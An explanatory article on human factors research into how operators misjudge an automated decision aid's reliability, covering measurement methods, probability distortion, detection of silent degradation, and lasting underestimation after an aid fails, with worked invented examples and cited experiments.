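# Why operators misjudge an automated system's reliability after it fails, and why the error can outlast the failure

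## Reliability, perceived reliability and the gap between them

Many jobs pair a person with an automated system that is usually right. Software classifies ships for a surveillance officer, warns air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft, or suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. A system that recommends an answer, which a person may accept or reject, is a decision aid. The person who uses, checks or supervises it is the operator. Operators work better with an aid if they know roughly how often it is right. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have found that operators often misjudge this. A period of failure can change the size and direction of their error, and the change can outlast the failure.

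Too much trust in automation and too little have both caused problems. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, describe a navigation system that malfunctioned aboard the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. An aid's reliability can change over time. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, point out that weather, sensor noise or a cyberattack can lower it. Operators who get no warning have to work out from experience that something has changed.

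### One aid over 160 cases

Suppose an aid classifies ships, and its operator learns after each one whether the aid was right. For 40 cases it is right 90% of the time. Then comes a bad spell of 40 cases in which it is right half the time. It returns to 90% and stays there for another 80 cases, yet the operator still judges it to be right only 78% of the time. (The figures are invented, here and wherever this case returns.)

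| Cases | Actual reliability | Perceived reliability | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 90% | 86% | −4 points |
| 41–80 | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| 81–160 | 90% | 78% | −12 points |

Actual reliability is the share of cases in which the aid is correct over a stated period or under a stated condition. Perceived reliability is the operator's estimate of the probability that the aid is correct. The estimation error is perceived reliability minus actual reliability, so it is positive when operators overestimate the aid and negative when they underestimate it.

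The accuracy of a reliability estimate depends on the period it is meant to cover. Over all 160 cases the aid got 36 + 20 + 72 = 128 right, which is 80%. An estimate of 78% is therefore nearly exact for everything the operator has watched the aid do, but 12 points too low for how it performs now. A single percentage also doesn't show what sort of mistakes an aid makes. An alarm that sounds falsely in ten cases out of a hundred is 90% reliable, and so is one that misses ten real emergencies in a hundred cases.

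Trust is distinct from perceived reliability, which is an estimate. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, here the aid, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They place it in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived reliability is a belief, and acceptance, meaning how often the operator follows the aid's advice, is behaviour.

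In the ship case, perceived reliability, trust and acceptance can easily change by different amounts. The operator's estimate of the aid's reliability fell from 86% before the bad spell to 78% after it. Trust, on a seven-point rating, might have dropped from 6 to 3, because one of the mistakes nearly let a hostile vessel through. Acceptance might not have changed at all. If the operator classifies 70% of ships correctly alone, and in any disagreement backs whichever judge seems more likely to be right, they will side with the aid every time at a perceived 78%, just as they did at 86%. A second operator who follows the same rule and has the same beliefs about the aid, but classifies 82% of ships correctly alone, will overrule the aid in every disagreement after the bad spell, although the aid is in fact the better judge. The estimation error is −12 points for both operators.

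Time pressure can have a similar effect. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have time to engage it. Trust and behaviour have also diverged in experiments. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, gave people in a simulated drone task an imperfect aid whose errors were biased towards either false alarms or misses. With the two kinds of error equally noticeable, trust fell by similar amounts, but compliance (acting when the aid raises an alarm) and reliance (not acting when it is silent) did not follow the same pattern.

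### How researchers measure perceived reliability

The most detailed way to measure perceived reliability is to ask for an estimate after every outcome. In the vessel-classification experiments that Strickland and colleagues reanalysed, students saw whether the aid had been right and then answered the question "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" on a slider from 0 to 100. Such frequent estimates form a curve that can reveal a recency effect, the extra influence of the latest outcomes on an estimate. The method is somewhat artificial, because an operator who has to rate an aid 160 times in a session probably attends to its record more closely than most people would at work.

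Most earlier studies asked once after each block of cases. That interrupts the task less, but if a block ends on a mistake, the researcher cannot tell how much of a low answer comes from that mistake and how much from the block as a whole.

For a retrospective estimate, researchers ask the operator at the end of the session how many of the 160 classifications the aid got right. This takes only one question but relies heavily on memory. It also measures perceived reliability over the whole session rather than at the current moment. In the ship case, the correct retrospective answer is 80%, while the correct answer about the next classification is 90%. A researcher who compared the retrospective answer with the aid's current rate would report that an operator who had made no error underestimated the aid by ten percentage points.

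In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) measured trust with bets instead of ratings, because money makes participants think harder and because what people report differs from what they do. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence score. For each answer, they decided whether it was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the truth. One group saw ten ordinary answers, then five that were confidently wrong, then 45 more ordinary ones. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in a group that saw only ordinary answers, and its bets stayed lower after the five wrong answers.

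Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the stake as a proxy for trust, and as a proxy for perceived reliability it is a poor one. People bet on their own verdict, so someone who is certain that an answer is wrong has every reason to stake the full 10 cents. The arithmetic of betting adds a further problem. If a correct verdict wins the stake *b* and a mistaken one loses it, a participant who gives the verdict a probability *q* of being correct expects to gain

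*bq* − *b*(1 − *q*) = *b*(2*q* − 1).

That is positive whenever *q* is above one half, so someone who cares only about average winnings should stake the maximum whether *q* is 0.55 or 0.95. The fall from 7 cents to 5 is good evidence that people became warier, but it can't be converted into percentage points of perceived reliability.

Much research uses none of these methods. Many studies still measure trust with one overall self-report, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out, even though calibration concerns how trust relates to capability, and that relation changes as people learn. Other studies count how often users follow the advice. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers use largely the same measures for calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are distinct concepts. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations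 for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 publications that tried to align users' trust with a system's abilities, and concluded that the choice of measure often limits how the results can be interpreted. They counted 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies. Of the laboratory studies, 29 explicitly recruited students and eight recruited experts.

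### Sensitivity and calibration

An operator's estimates are sensitive if they rise and fall with actual reliability, and calibrated if they equal it. After the bad spell in the ship case, actual reliability rose 40 points and the operator's estimate rose 16. The operator noticed the improvement but still ended 12 points too low. Estimates can also be calibrated on average without being sensitive. An operator who answered 80% after every case would match the aid's overall record without learning anything from the cases. Lee and See use an older word, resolution, for something close to sensitivity. When resolution is low, large changes in what the automation can do produce only small changes in trust.

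A correlation between an operator's estimates and actual reliability measures only sensitivity. Subtracting 12 points from every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, a study outside automation, 22 people watched a changing sequence of displays and reported the relative frequency in the last one. Every person's answers correlated with the true values at better than 0.71, but most people overestimated the small frequencies and underestimated the large ones.

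Studies usually find that people underestimate the reliability of decision aids. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis, confirmed that perceived reliability is often below actual reliability, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes the same tendency in people who work with imperfect automation. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, found a similar pattern in behaviour in two experiments with 208 and 163 participants. People were sensitive to reliability, trusting and depending on the automation more when it was more reliable, but they still depended too little on highly reliable automation.

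*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability*, published online in *Human Factors* in March 2026, examines users' sensitivity and calibration when they estimate the reliability of a decision support system, as their exposure to the system and the salience of its errors vary. These two variables probably affect estimates differently. More exposure gives an operator more outcomes to count, so chance has less effect on the estimate. Errors too subtle for the operator to notice push the estimate upwards, however many cases the operator sees.

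### When a measured gap misleads

Some of what looks like estimation error is luck. Suppose an aid has a 90% chance of being right on each case. It will make no mistakes in about 35% of ten-case runs (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and two or more in about 26%. Over *n* cases, the observed share correct has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*), which is 9.5 percentage points for ten cases and 4.7 for forty. An operator who says 80% after ten cases may therefore have counted correctly. In the betting study, the simulation gave each ordinary answer a 70% chance of being right, so the share correct in a participant's first ten questions had a standard deviation of about 14 points.

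The vessel experiments avoided this by fixing the number of correct classifications in advance. In the 90% phases of one experiment, the aid classified exactly nine of every ten vessels correctly. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a correct answer slightly more likely after a mistake than after another correct answer. Once the one mistake in a block of ten has happened, the aid is certain to be right for the rest of that block, so the true probability for the "next classification" is 100%. An operator who had worked out the pattern could exploit it. For anyone else, 90% is the sensible answer, and it remains the fair standard for judging operators' estimates.

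When an aid is right 90% of the time, an operator can overestimate it by at most 10 points but underestimate it by as many as 90, so careless answers lower the average estimate. Strickland and colleagues modelled each answer as the person's belief plus random noise, on a bell curve cut off at 0% and 100%. The typical spread of that noise, σ, was between 0.10 and 0.21 depending on the experimental group. With σ at 0.14, a common value in their results, people who all believe that the aid is 90% reliable give answers that average about 84%. With σ at 0.21, the average is about 79%. At a belief of 50%, the cut-offs are equally far away and the average stays at 50%. A researcher who compares estimation errors at 90% and 50% could therefore find more underestimation at 90% even if people's beliefs are correct at both levels.

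The slider in the vessel experiments went back to 50 before every question, and Strickland and colleagues warn that this may have anchored the answers, that is, biased them towards 50. If everyone stopped a tenth of the way short of the answer they meant to give, a belief of 90% would come out as 86%, and a belief of 30% as 32%. People would then seem to overestimate an aid that is doing badly and underestimate one that is doing well, which is the pattern researchers look for when they study failure and recovery. A bias of this size would also account for all of the −4 points in the first row of the ship table. Leaving the slider at the previous answer is not clearly better. Earlier researchers did this, and critics have argued that it discouraged people from entering small revisions and made their beliefs appear to move in jumps. Resetting the slider at least makes every answer take some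 effort, and the researchers in the vessel experiments could exclude people who seemed to be making none. They dropped 20 of 260 students, some for leaving the slider at 50 more than half the time.

### Distorted probabilities in general

Underestimation of a good aid may have little to do with automation. People overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones in many tasks, and psychologists often describe the pattern with a linear-in-log-odds formula, which Zhang and Maloney proposed. The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, λ(*p*) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. In the version that *Probabilistic Inference* uses, a true probability *p* leads to a judged probability *r* such that

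λ(*r*) = γ λ(*p*) + (1 − γ) λ(*p*₀).

Here *p*₀ is the one probability that the person judges without distortion, and γ sets the strength of the distortion. When γ is 1 there is no distortion, and when it is below 1 the person's judgements fall closer to *p*₀ than the true probabilities do.

If γ = 0.6 and *p*₀ = 50%, an operator would judge an aid that is right 90% of the time to be about 79% reliable, 11 points too low, even if the aid had never had a bad spell. The aid's log-odds are ln 9 ≈ 2.197. Because the log-odds of *p*₀ are zero, the log-odds of the operator's estimate are 0.6 × 2.197 ≈ 1.318, which convert to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.318) ≈ 0.79. Strickland and colleagues allowed for distortions of this form in a supplementary analysis of the vessel data. Their conclusions about how people learn largely held, although the extra parameters made some of the models hard to fit.

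The formula describes the distortion but doesn't explain it. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to noise in the brain's representation of probability, which systematically biases even the best guess a person can make. Some earlier accounts attribute the bias to the ends of the scale and predict the most distortion at 0% and 100%. Tong and colleagues tested the rival accounts on data from 86 people who had judged what percentage of dots were one colour. The data fitted better if the brain represents probabilities most precisely near the two ends, which makes the distortion shrink there. The difference between the accounts matters in practice for very reliable aids. With γ still at 0.6, the log-odds formula turns 99% into 94%, an error of 5 points, compared with 11 for the 90% aid.

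Since a ceiling, a slider or a general distortion can each produce underestimation without any failure, the 12-point gap at the end of the ship case is weak evidence that the bad spell had a lasting effect. The change in the same operator's estimate at the same actual reliability is better evidence. It fell from 86% to 78%, and something that arose between the two estimates must have caused that 8-point drop. A comparison group whose aid never failed would show whether boredom or fatigue could be the cause. Even this comparison is imperfect, because failure may make people's answers noisier as well as lower, and noise alone can lower the average. In the vessel experiments, σ was 0.14 in the group with the largest drop in reliability and 0.10 in the group with the medium drop. If everyone in both groups had believed that the aid was 90% reliable, those noise levels would still have put their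 average answers at about 84% and 87%, respectively.

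## Whether operators notice an unannounced drop

The temporary drop in the ship case, from 90% to 50%, would be hard to overlook, but many drops are smaller. Silent degradation is a drop in reliability that the system does not announce. It can be caused by a dirty camera lens or an unannounced update to an AI model. Even an aid that is working properly makes some mistakes, so operators can attribute a few extra ones to bad luck.

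### The phone-screen experiment

In *Can Humans Timely and Accurately Perceive Silent Failures in Automated Decision Aids?* (2026), Tan, Xu and Ma had 60 participants look for scratches on smartphone screens with an automated aid. Each scenario began with 60 training cases, and 40 more if needed, in which participants learned how reliable the aid was (right either 75% or 90% of the time). Over the next 100 cases, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 points lower. Participants checked the aid's individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its reliability had fallen and stayed down. The aid's errors were either false alarms or misses, depending on the scenario. Each participant completed all 12 combinations of starting reliability, size of drop and error type.

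People reported larger drops sooner and more accurately. They were slower but more accurate when the aid started at 90% reliability than when it started at 75%.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, returned to the same data to find out how large a drop must be before people report it. For each of the 720 runs (60 people, 12 scenarios), they noted whether the participant had pressed the button by case 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. They pooled false alarms and misses, so their results average over the two. Then they fitted a curve for each starting level and each number of cases. If *d* is the drop in percentage points and *P* is the probability that a participant has reported a failure,

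ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = α + β*d*.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a report, α reflects how readily people report a failure when there has been no drop, and β is the amount each point of drop adds to the log-odds. The detection threshold is the drop at which *P* reaches 50%. The log-odds are zero there, so the threshold equals −α/β.

After 100 cases, the threshold calculated from α and β was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% (α = −0.788, β = 0.312) and 4.6 points for the aid that started at 90% (α = −2.359, β = 0.514). The difference was 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.2).

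### Thresholds and false reports

The threshold may be lower for the 75% aid because people are more sensitive to drops in a mediocre aid than in a good one, or because they press the button more readily whether or not the aid has declined. The fitted curves can separate these explanations, since setting the drop to zero in the formula gives the rate of false reports. That rate is 1/(1 + e^0.788) ≈ 31% for the 75% aid and 1/(1 + e^2.359) ≈ 9% for the 90% aid. The table gives the probability of a report for all six combinations of starting level and drop. Its last column describes an imaginary person who only counts mistakes and reports a failure at the 28th if the aid started at 75% and at the 15th if it started at 90%.

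| Reliability in training, then in monitoring | Expected mistakes in 100 cases | Typical participant reports a failure | Counter reports a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, then 75% | 25 | 31% | 28% |
| 75%, then 70% | 30 | 68% | 70% |
| 75%, then 65% | 35 | 91% | 94% |
| 90%, then 90% | 10 | 9% | 7% |
| 90%, then 85% | 15 | 55% | 54% |
| 90%, then 80% | 20 | 94% | 92% |

A 5-point drop from 75% raised the typical participant's chance of reporting a failure by 37 points, from 31% to 68%. The same drop from 90% raised it by 46 points. By this measure, people distinguished a drop from no drop somewhat better with the 90% aid, although its threshold was higher. They were also more likely to report a failure in that aid when the drop exceeded about 8 points, where the two fitted curves cross. This makes sense, because five extra mistakes per hundred cases are a 50% increase for an aid that normally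 makes ten, but only a 20% increase for one that normally makes 25.

Eight of the 12 scenarios contained a drop, so a participant who reported drops readily would usually be right, even with a false-report rate of 31%. Reporting that readily would work badly where drops are rare. If an aid's reliability fell from 90% to 80% in one of every 20 stretches of 100 cases, an operator who reported drops as readily as the typical participant would catch nearly all of them, but almost two thirds of that operator's reports would be false. Real operators would probably learn to report less often, and would then miss more drops.

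"Typical" here means a participant in the middle of the range of readiness to report a failure. Participants varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.9 in log-odds. If reliability stayed at 75%, someone one standard deviation readier than the middle would report a failure 75% of the time, and someone one standard deviation more reluctant would do so only 6% of the time. A single threshold therefore describes few individual operators well. The spread also makes the average over all participants differ from the typical participant's figure. With no drop, the fitted model implies average reporting rates of about 38% at 75% reliability and 18% at 90%.

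The thresholds for short periods need more caution, because no participant met a drop of more than 10 points. The 20-case thresholds, 18.2 points for the 75% aid and 15.7 for the 90% aid, are extrapolated along a curve that nobody has checked for drops that large. The 40-case threshold for the 75% aid, at 10.1 points, is also just out of range. A 10-point drop is within the tested range, and even then the typical participant had only about a 14% chance of having reported anything by case 20, whichever level the aid started from. There is also no good evidence that the starting level affects the threshold in the early periods. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero at 20, 40 and 60 cases, and excludes it only at 80 and 100.

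### What 100 cases can reveal

Chance variation accounts for much of the difficulty in noticing a drop. If mistakes are independent, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes an average of 10 mistakes in 100 cases, with a standard deviation of three. If its reliability falls to 80%, it averages 20 mistakes, with a standard deviation of four, so the two ranges overlap only a little. But when reliability falls from 75% to 70%, the average rises only from 25 mistakes to 30, and either count typically varies by four or five by chance. A count of 27 or 28 could easily come from an aid that has declined or from one that hasn't.

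A standard approximation gives the number of cases that a perfect counter would need. To hold the risk of a false report and the risk of a missed drop to 5% each, when reliability falls from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the counter must watch about

*n* = {1.645 [√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)}²

cases, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. For a fall from 90% to 80%, *n* is about 130. For a fall from 75% to 70% it is about 860, more than eight times as many as the participants saw.

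By the end of the 100 cases, the typical participant was getting about as much out of the evidence as the counter in the table. The counter's two cut-offs were chosen to match participants' behaviour, so the agreement in any one row means little, but a single cut-off for each starting level reproduces all three rows to within about three points. The comparison makes participants look better than they were if the aid's mistakes were spaced more evenly than independent draws would be, since counting would then work better too. Tan and colleagues describe the error cues only as "partly stochastic". On the other hand, the counter is given the exact starting level, whereas participants had to learn it from 60 training cases. Over that many cases, the observed share correct for a 75% aid has a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Someone whose aid happened to get 48 of the 60 right would take 80%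 as normal, and would later see a 5-point decline in an aid that had not changed.

Participants behaved as if they required about three more mistakes than expected before reporting a drop in the 75% aid, and about five more for the 90% aid. Part of this difference between the aids is sensible whatever people expect. Because two scenarios in three contained a drop, someone counting mistakes who wanted to be right as often as possible should report a drop at the 27th mistake for the 75% aid and the 13th for the 90% aid, which are two and three more than expected. Participants were more cautious than this by about one mistake with the 75% aid and two with the 90% aid. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record creates a strong expectation, so operators put the first extra mistakes down to chance. That is plausible, but only the small remaining difference between the aids needs a psychological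 explanation.

Operators at work will probably be worse at noticing a drop than these participants were. Participants had to watch for a decline, and they had a button for reporting it and a clear moment from which it might begin. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which passive monitoring made people less aware of the situation and slower to take over after automation failed.

### Judging a robot after six attempts

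People can misjudge even large changes in reliability if they stop watching too soon. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students wore a virtual-reality headset and watched a robot arm sort objects into two coloured bins, one object every four seconds. The robot was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Students pressed a button when they felt they knew how reliable it was, and its reliability then rose or fell by 25 or 50 percentage points or stayed the same. They pressed again when they noticed a change, and once more when they were confident about the new level. Then they said whether reliability had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Each student judged 27 such robots, mixed with ten decoys whose random reliability levels kept the students from learning the three real ones.

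The students answered correctly 67% of the time when the robot's reliability changed by 50 percentage points and 48% of the time when it changed by 25. When reliability hadn't changed, they were right only 36% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three answers. Even when reliability fell from 75% to 25%, three answers in ten were wrong.

The students said they were confident after a median of five to seven objects, depending on the condition. With six objects and a robot that is right half the time, the share correct has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so a 25-point change is only slightly larger than the variation expected by chance. The size and direction of the change made no clear difference to how long the students watched, but in the phone-screen experiment people reported larger drops sooner. This may be because a robot trial ended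 only when the student answered, while the phone-screen participants could carry on without pressing anything. Students who watched for longer tended to be more accurate, and watching time accounted for about 44% of the variation in accuracy between students.

Besides answering too soon, the students made poor use of the few outcomes they saw. Furuya and colleagues compared them with simple counting. Suppose a robot starts at 50% accuracy, and an observer who sees it place six objects answers "up" after four or more correct placements, "down" after two or fewer and "no change" after exactly three. This rule is right 83% of the time when the robot's accuracy changes to 75% or 25%, and 31% of the time when it stays at 50%. The students were right 50% of the time when it rose to 75%, 47% when it fell to 25% and 23% when it stayed at 50%.

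The comparison is less convincing for robots that started at 75%. Under the benchmark, five correct placements out of seven count as a sign both of a fall to 50% and of no change. No single rule could give both answers, so the benchmark overstates what counting could achieve. The counting rule also depends on knowing the starting level. Students who misjudged that level before pressing the first button could go wrong however carefully they counted afterwards, and the researchers did not record how long that first stage lasted. The phone-screen participants, whose results came close to those from counting, had at least 60 training cases with each aid.

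### From a missed drop to an overestimate

An operator who misses a drop in an aid's reliability can come to overestimate the aid without changing their estimate. If an operator correctly believes that an aid is 90% reliable, and its reliability slips to 80% while the estimate stays at 90%, the estimation error goes from zero to +10 points.

If an operator misses a drop in reliability, the resulting error depends on the operator's earlier estimate. The ship operator, who started at 86%, would overestimate an aid that had silently fallen to 80% by only 6 points. After the bad spell, the same operator's estimate was 78%, so it would happen to be within 2 points of correct if the operator missed a drop to 80%. Operators commonly underestimate good aids, and this gives them some protection against small silent drops.

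Operators overestimate an aid's reliability for longer when its mistakes accumulate more slowly. According to the fitted curves, after reliability fell from 90% to 80%, the typical participant had a 53% chance of reporting a failure by case 40 and a 79% chance by case 60. By case 40, the aid would have made about eight mistakes instead of the usual four. After a fall to 85%, the typical participant had a 45% chance of still having reported nothing by case 100.

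Participants who did not press the button may still have lowered their estimates. The button recorded only a yes-or-no decision, and someone whose estimate had fallen from 90% to 84% might not have felt sure enough to press it. That person would overestimate an 80% aid by 4 points, not 10. A press also does not show how far the estimate fell. Believing in a drop that never happened probably leads participants to rate the aid too low, and with the 75% aid the typical participant falsely reported a drop in about three runs out of ten.

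Operators can notice a drop and still overestimate the system's reliability. When the ship classifier fell to 50%, its operator noticed but lowered the estimate only to 62%. After drops of 20 to 60 points, how far operators revise their estimates matters more than whether they notice a problem.

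## How the size of a failure affects the error during and after it

The phone-screen experiment tested drops of at most 10 percentage points. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) tested drops of 20, 40 and 60 points in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*. They lowered the reliability of an aid that classifies vessels, restored it later, and asked participants to estimate its reliability after every case. People who had experienced low reliability gave lower estimates even when the aid was working well again. Strickland and colleagues later reanalysed this experiment together with two others by the same group.

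### The vessel-classification task

Each vessel appears as a small white circle on a map of sea depths. The program highlights one, and the participant uses a set of rules to assign it to one of six classes, such as cargo vessel. The participant then rates how likely that answer is to be correct. The aid's recommendation appears only after this rating, and the participant accepts or rejects it. The next screen shows the correct class, the participant's answer, the aid's answer and the slider for estimating the aid's reliability.

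This procedure makes an aid easier to judge than it would be in most jobs. In every case, participants learn whether the aid was right, even when they rejected its advice, and they have no other tasks. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busier operators may stop tracking an aid's performance for a while and fall back on their earlier estimate.

In another respect, the task is harder than real work. The aid's mistakes were unrelated to the features of the vessels, so participants could not learn that it was good with some vessels and poor with others. They could only revise one overall estimate of its reliability. Operators can sometimes make finer distinctions. Strickland and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows that an algorithm does badly for patients with particular symptoms. After a run of failures with such patients, the doctor can distrust the algorithm for them and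 keep a high estimate of its reliability for other patients.

### Drops of 20, 40 and 60 points

At the start of the drop experiment, the researchers told participants that the aid's past performance indicated 90% reliability. The aid got 36 of the first 40 vessels right. Over the next 40, its accuracy fell to 70%, 50% or 30%, depending on the group, and for the last 80 it returned to 90%. The researchers didn't warn participants about either change. The three groups saw 12, 20 and 28 mistakes during the drop, compared with four over the first 40 vessels. The eight groups in the vessel experiments averaged 30 students each.

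Participants seem to have underestimated the aid's reliability before it failed. Hutchinson and colleagues report that estimates did not match actual reliability at the outset. When Strickland and colleagues fitted a learning model to the answers, the estimated starting beliefs averaged 77%, 80% and 84% in the groups with the small, medium and large drops in reliability. All three groups had received the same information, and the differences between them could be due to chance. The typical estimated starting belief was about 10 points below the reliability that the researchers had just announced.

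The model allows for the ceiling at 100%, so the ceiling doesn't explain the shortfall. The slider might explain some of it, but people would have had to stop a quarter of the way short of the answer they meant to give. The fitted starting beliefs are also rough. In another of the vessel experiments, they were 58% for one group and 78% for another, although neither group had yet seen the aid do anything.

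During the drop, most people should have begun to overestimate the aid's reliability. Strickland and colleagues' summary is that estimates in all three experiments moved towards actual reliability but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. An operator who believes that an aid is 80% reliable overestimates it by 50 percentage points when it falls to 30%, and by 30 points if it falls to 50%. Lagging estimates would leave much of that error in place for some time. If the aid falls only to 70%, the overestimate starts at 10 points, and a few extra mistakes could remove it. Because people had underestimated the aid earlier, it is hard to predict whether they would overestimate or underestimate it during the smallest drop.

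After the drop, estimates were too low, but the size of the lasting error is less clear. In their abstract, Hutchinson and colleagues report the result for low reliability in general. They do not report there whether a 60-point drop left a larger underestimate than a 20-point drop, or how much of it remained by the 160th vessel. Strickland and colleagues plot each group's average answers but tabulate only their models' parameters.

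In the reanalysis, a model in which the estimate never changes was the best fit for almost half of the small-drop participants whose answers clearly favoured one model. The corresponding share was about a quarter in the medium-drop group and very small in the large-drop group. Some of these people may have been answering without thinking, but there is no reason for careless participants to be concentrated in one group. More likely, the small drop of 20 points moved many people's estimates too little to stand out from the noise in their answers.

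No group in this experiment had an aid that stayed at 90%, so boredom or fatigue could explain part of any fall in estimates from before the drop to the end. A difference between the groups would be better evidence that the failure caused the fall, because every group saw the same number of cases. But noisier answers in the large-drop group could account for about three points of its difference from the medium-drop group.

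### How one revision leads to two opposite errors

The errors during and after a drop are closely connected. Let *e*₀ be the estimation error before the drop and *D* the drop size. Suppose the operator lowers the estimate by a share *k* of the drop. At the end of the bad period, the error is

*e*₀ + (1 − *k*)*D*.

When reliability recovers, it rises by *D* at once and the estimate has not yet moved, so the error becomes

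*e*₀ − *kD*.

If the operator then regains a share *m* of the lost ground, the final error is

*e*₀ − (1 − *m*)*kD*.

An operator who learns more from the failure has a larger *k*, and so overestimates the aid's reliability by less while it is failing but underestimates it by more when it recovers. If the operator misses the drop, *k* is zero, and the error returns to its size before the failure as soon as the aid recovers.

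In the ship case, the operator's estimate fell 24 points in response to a 40-point drop and later regained 16 of those 24 points, so *k* = 0.6 and *m* = 2/3. The table applies the same shares to all three drop sizes. It also includes an imaginary observer who remembers every outcome and always estimates reliability as the aid's average record so far.

| Reliability during the drop | Person | Error at the end of the drop | Error as the aid recovers | Error after 80 more cases |
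|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Ship operator | +4 | −16 | −8 |
| 70% | Averaging observer | +10 | −10 | −5 |
| 50% | Ship operator | +12 | −28 | −12 |
| 50% | Averaging observer | +20 | −20 | −10 |
| 30% | Ship operator | +20 | −40 | −16 |
| 30% | Averaging observer | +30 | −30 | −15 |

The observer's errors grow in proportion to the drop, and so does the lasting part of the ship operator's error, which is 4, 8 or 12 points on top of the original 4. Because the observer gives mistakes and successes equal weight, a lasting underestimate doesn't prove that people give failures extra weight. They may be including too much of the aid's past performance in their estimates. This can't fully explain the vessel data, however, because Strickland and colleagues found that people gave the latest outcomes extra weight and that very few participants behaved like the observer.

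Real operators may not respond in proportion to the size of the drop. If some people don't react to a 20-point drop, the average *k* for small drops is lower, and the average lasting error after a 60-point drop would be more than three times as large as after a 20-point one. A very large drop could instead leave little lasting error. An aid that gets seven vessels in ten wrong has plainly broken down, and an operator might treat the breakdown as a separate episode and give it little weight when judging the aid once it works again. That operator's *k* and *m* would both be high, so the error would be large at the moment of recovery and almost zero later. The drop experiment was well designed to distinguish these possibilities because its groups differed only in the depth of the drop.

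### Failure and ordinary underestimation

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites work by Wiegmann and colleagues as evidence that people also underestimate the reliability of decision aids when that reliability has not changed. Strickland and colleagues cite Wiegmann and colleagues for the finding that people adjust their estimates as they gain experience. Both results can be true, because an estimate can follow changes in reliability while staying below it.

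A control group in a companion experiment helps to separate this ordinary underestimation from the effect of failure. For one group, the aid was right on 95% of the first 40 vessels and 55% of the next 40, and then went through both levels again. Another group met the same levels in the opposite order. For the control group, the aid stayed at 75%, getting seven vessels right in half of the blocks of ten and eight in the other half. Each group saw the aid classify 120 of 160 vessels correctly, but the mistakes were spread differently over time.

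If the control group's estimates settled below 75%, a change in reliability could not be the cause. But subtracting the control group's error from the error of a group whose aid was at 95% would be wrong, because the ceiling lowers answers much more at 95% than at 75%. With the noise levels that Strickland and colleagues fitted, control participants who all believed the correct figure of 75% would give answers averaging about 73%. Participants who all believed 95% would average about 87% in the group that started at 95%, and about 81% in the group that started at 55%, where answers were noisier.

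This also complicates comparing the two groups with changing aids. One group had its first 95% period with no earlier failure, and the other had it after 40 cases at 55%. Lower estimates in the second group would look like an effect of the failure, but noise could account for up to about six points of the difference.

A better comparison is within the group that started at 95% reliability and returned to it after a period at 55%. In the first period, these participants were still learning about an aid that nobody had described to them, and their fitted starting belief was 74%, so their estimates had to rise considerably. They had much more experience by the second period, so if their estimates were lower then, the obvious explanation is the period at 55%. Any steady decline in the control group's estimates would show how much boredom or fatigue contributes over 160 cases. Hutchinson and colleagues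 found that experience of low reliability reduced estimates during later high reliability.

The students in this experiment are unlikely to have underestimated the aid because they had expected it to be perfect. The fitted starting beliefs about its reliability in the three groups were 67%, 69% and 74%, so students who knew nothing about the aid apparently expected it to be wrong in more than a quarter of cases. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, ordinary underestimation may come from a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect flawless performance and react strongly when they don't get it. That explanation may matter more for products that people already know and admire.

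The remaining vessel experiment, which the research group published separately, changed the aid's reliability only once. For the first 40 cases, the aid was right 90% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. For the next 80, it was right 75% of the time in both. The two groups' answers were equally noisy, so the ceiling affects them about equally. Apart from chance, any difference between their later estimates therefore comes from what they saw in the first 40 cases.

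Averaging the whole record would give a final estimate of 80% in the group whose aid had declined and 70% in the group whose aid had improved. Participants' estimates also lagged behind the aid's actual reliability, so they should have tended to overestimate it after the decline and underestimate it after the improvement. Operators therefore tend to remain too confident if the aid never recovers, and become too sceptical if it recovers faster than their lowered estimate rises.

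### One failure of several kinds

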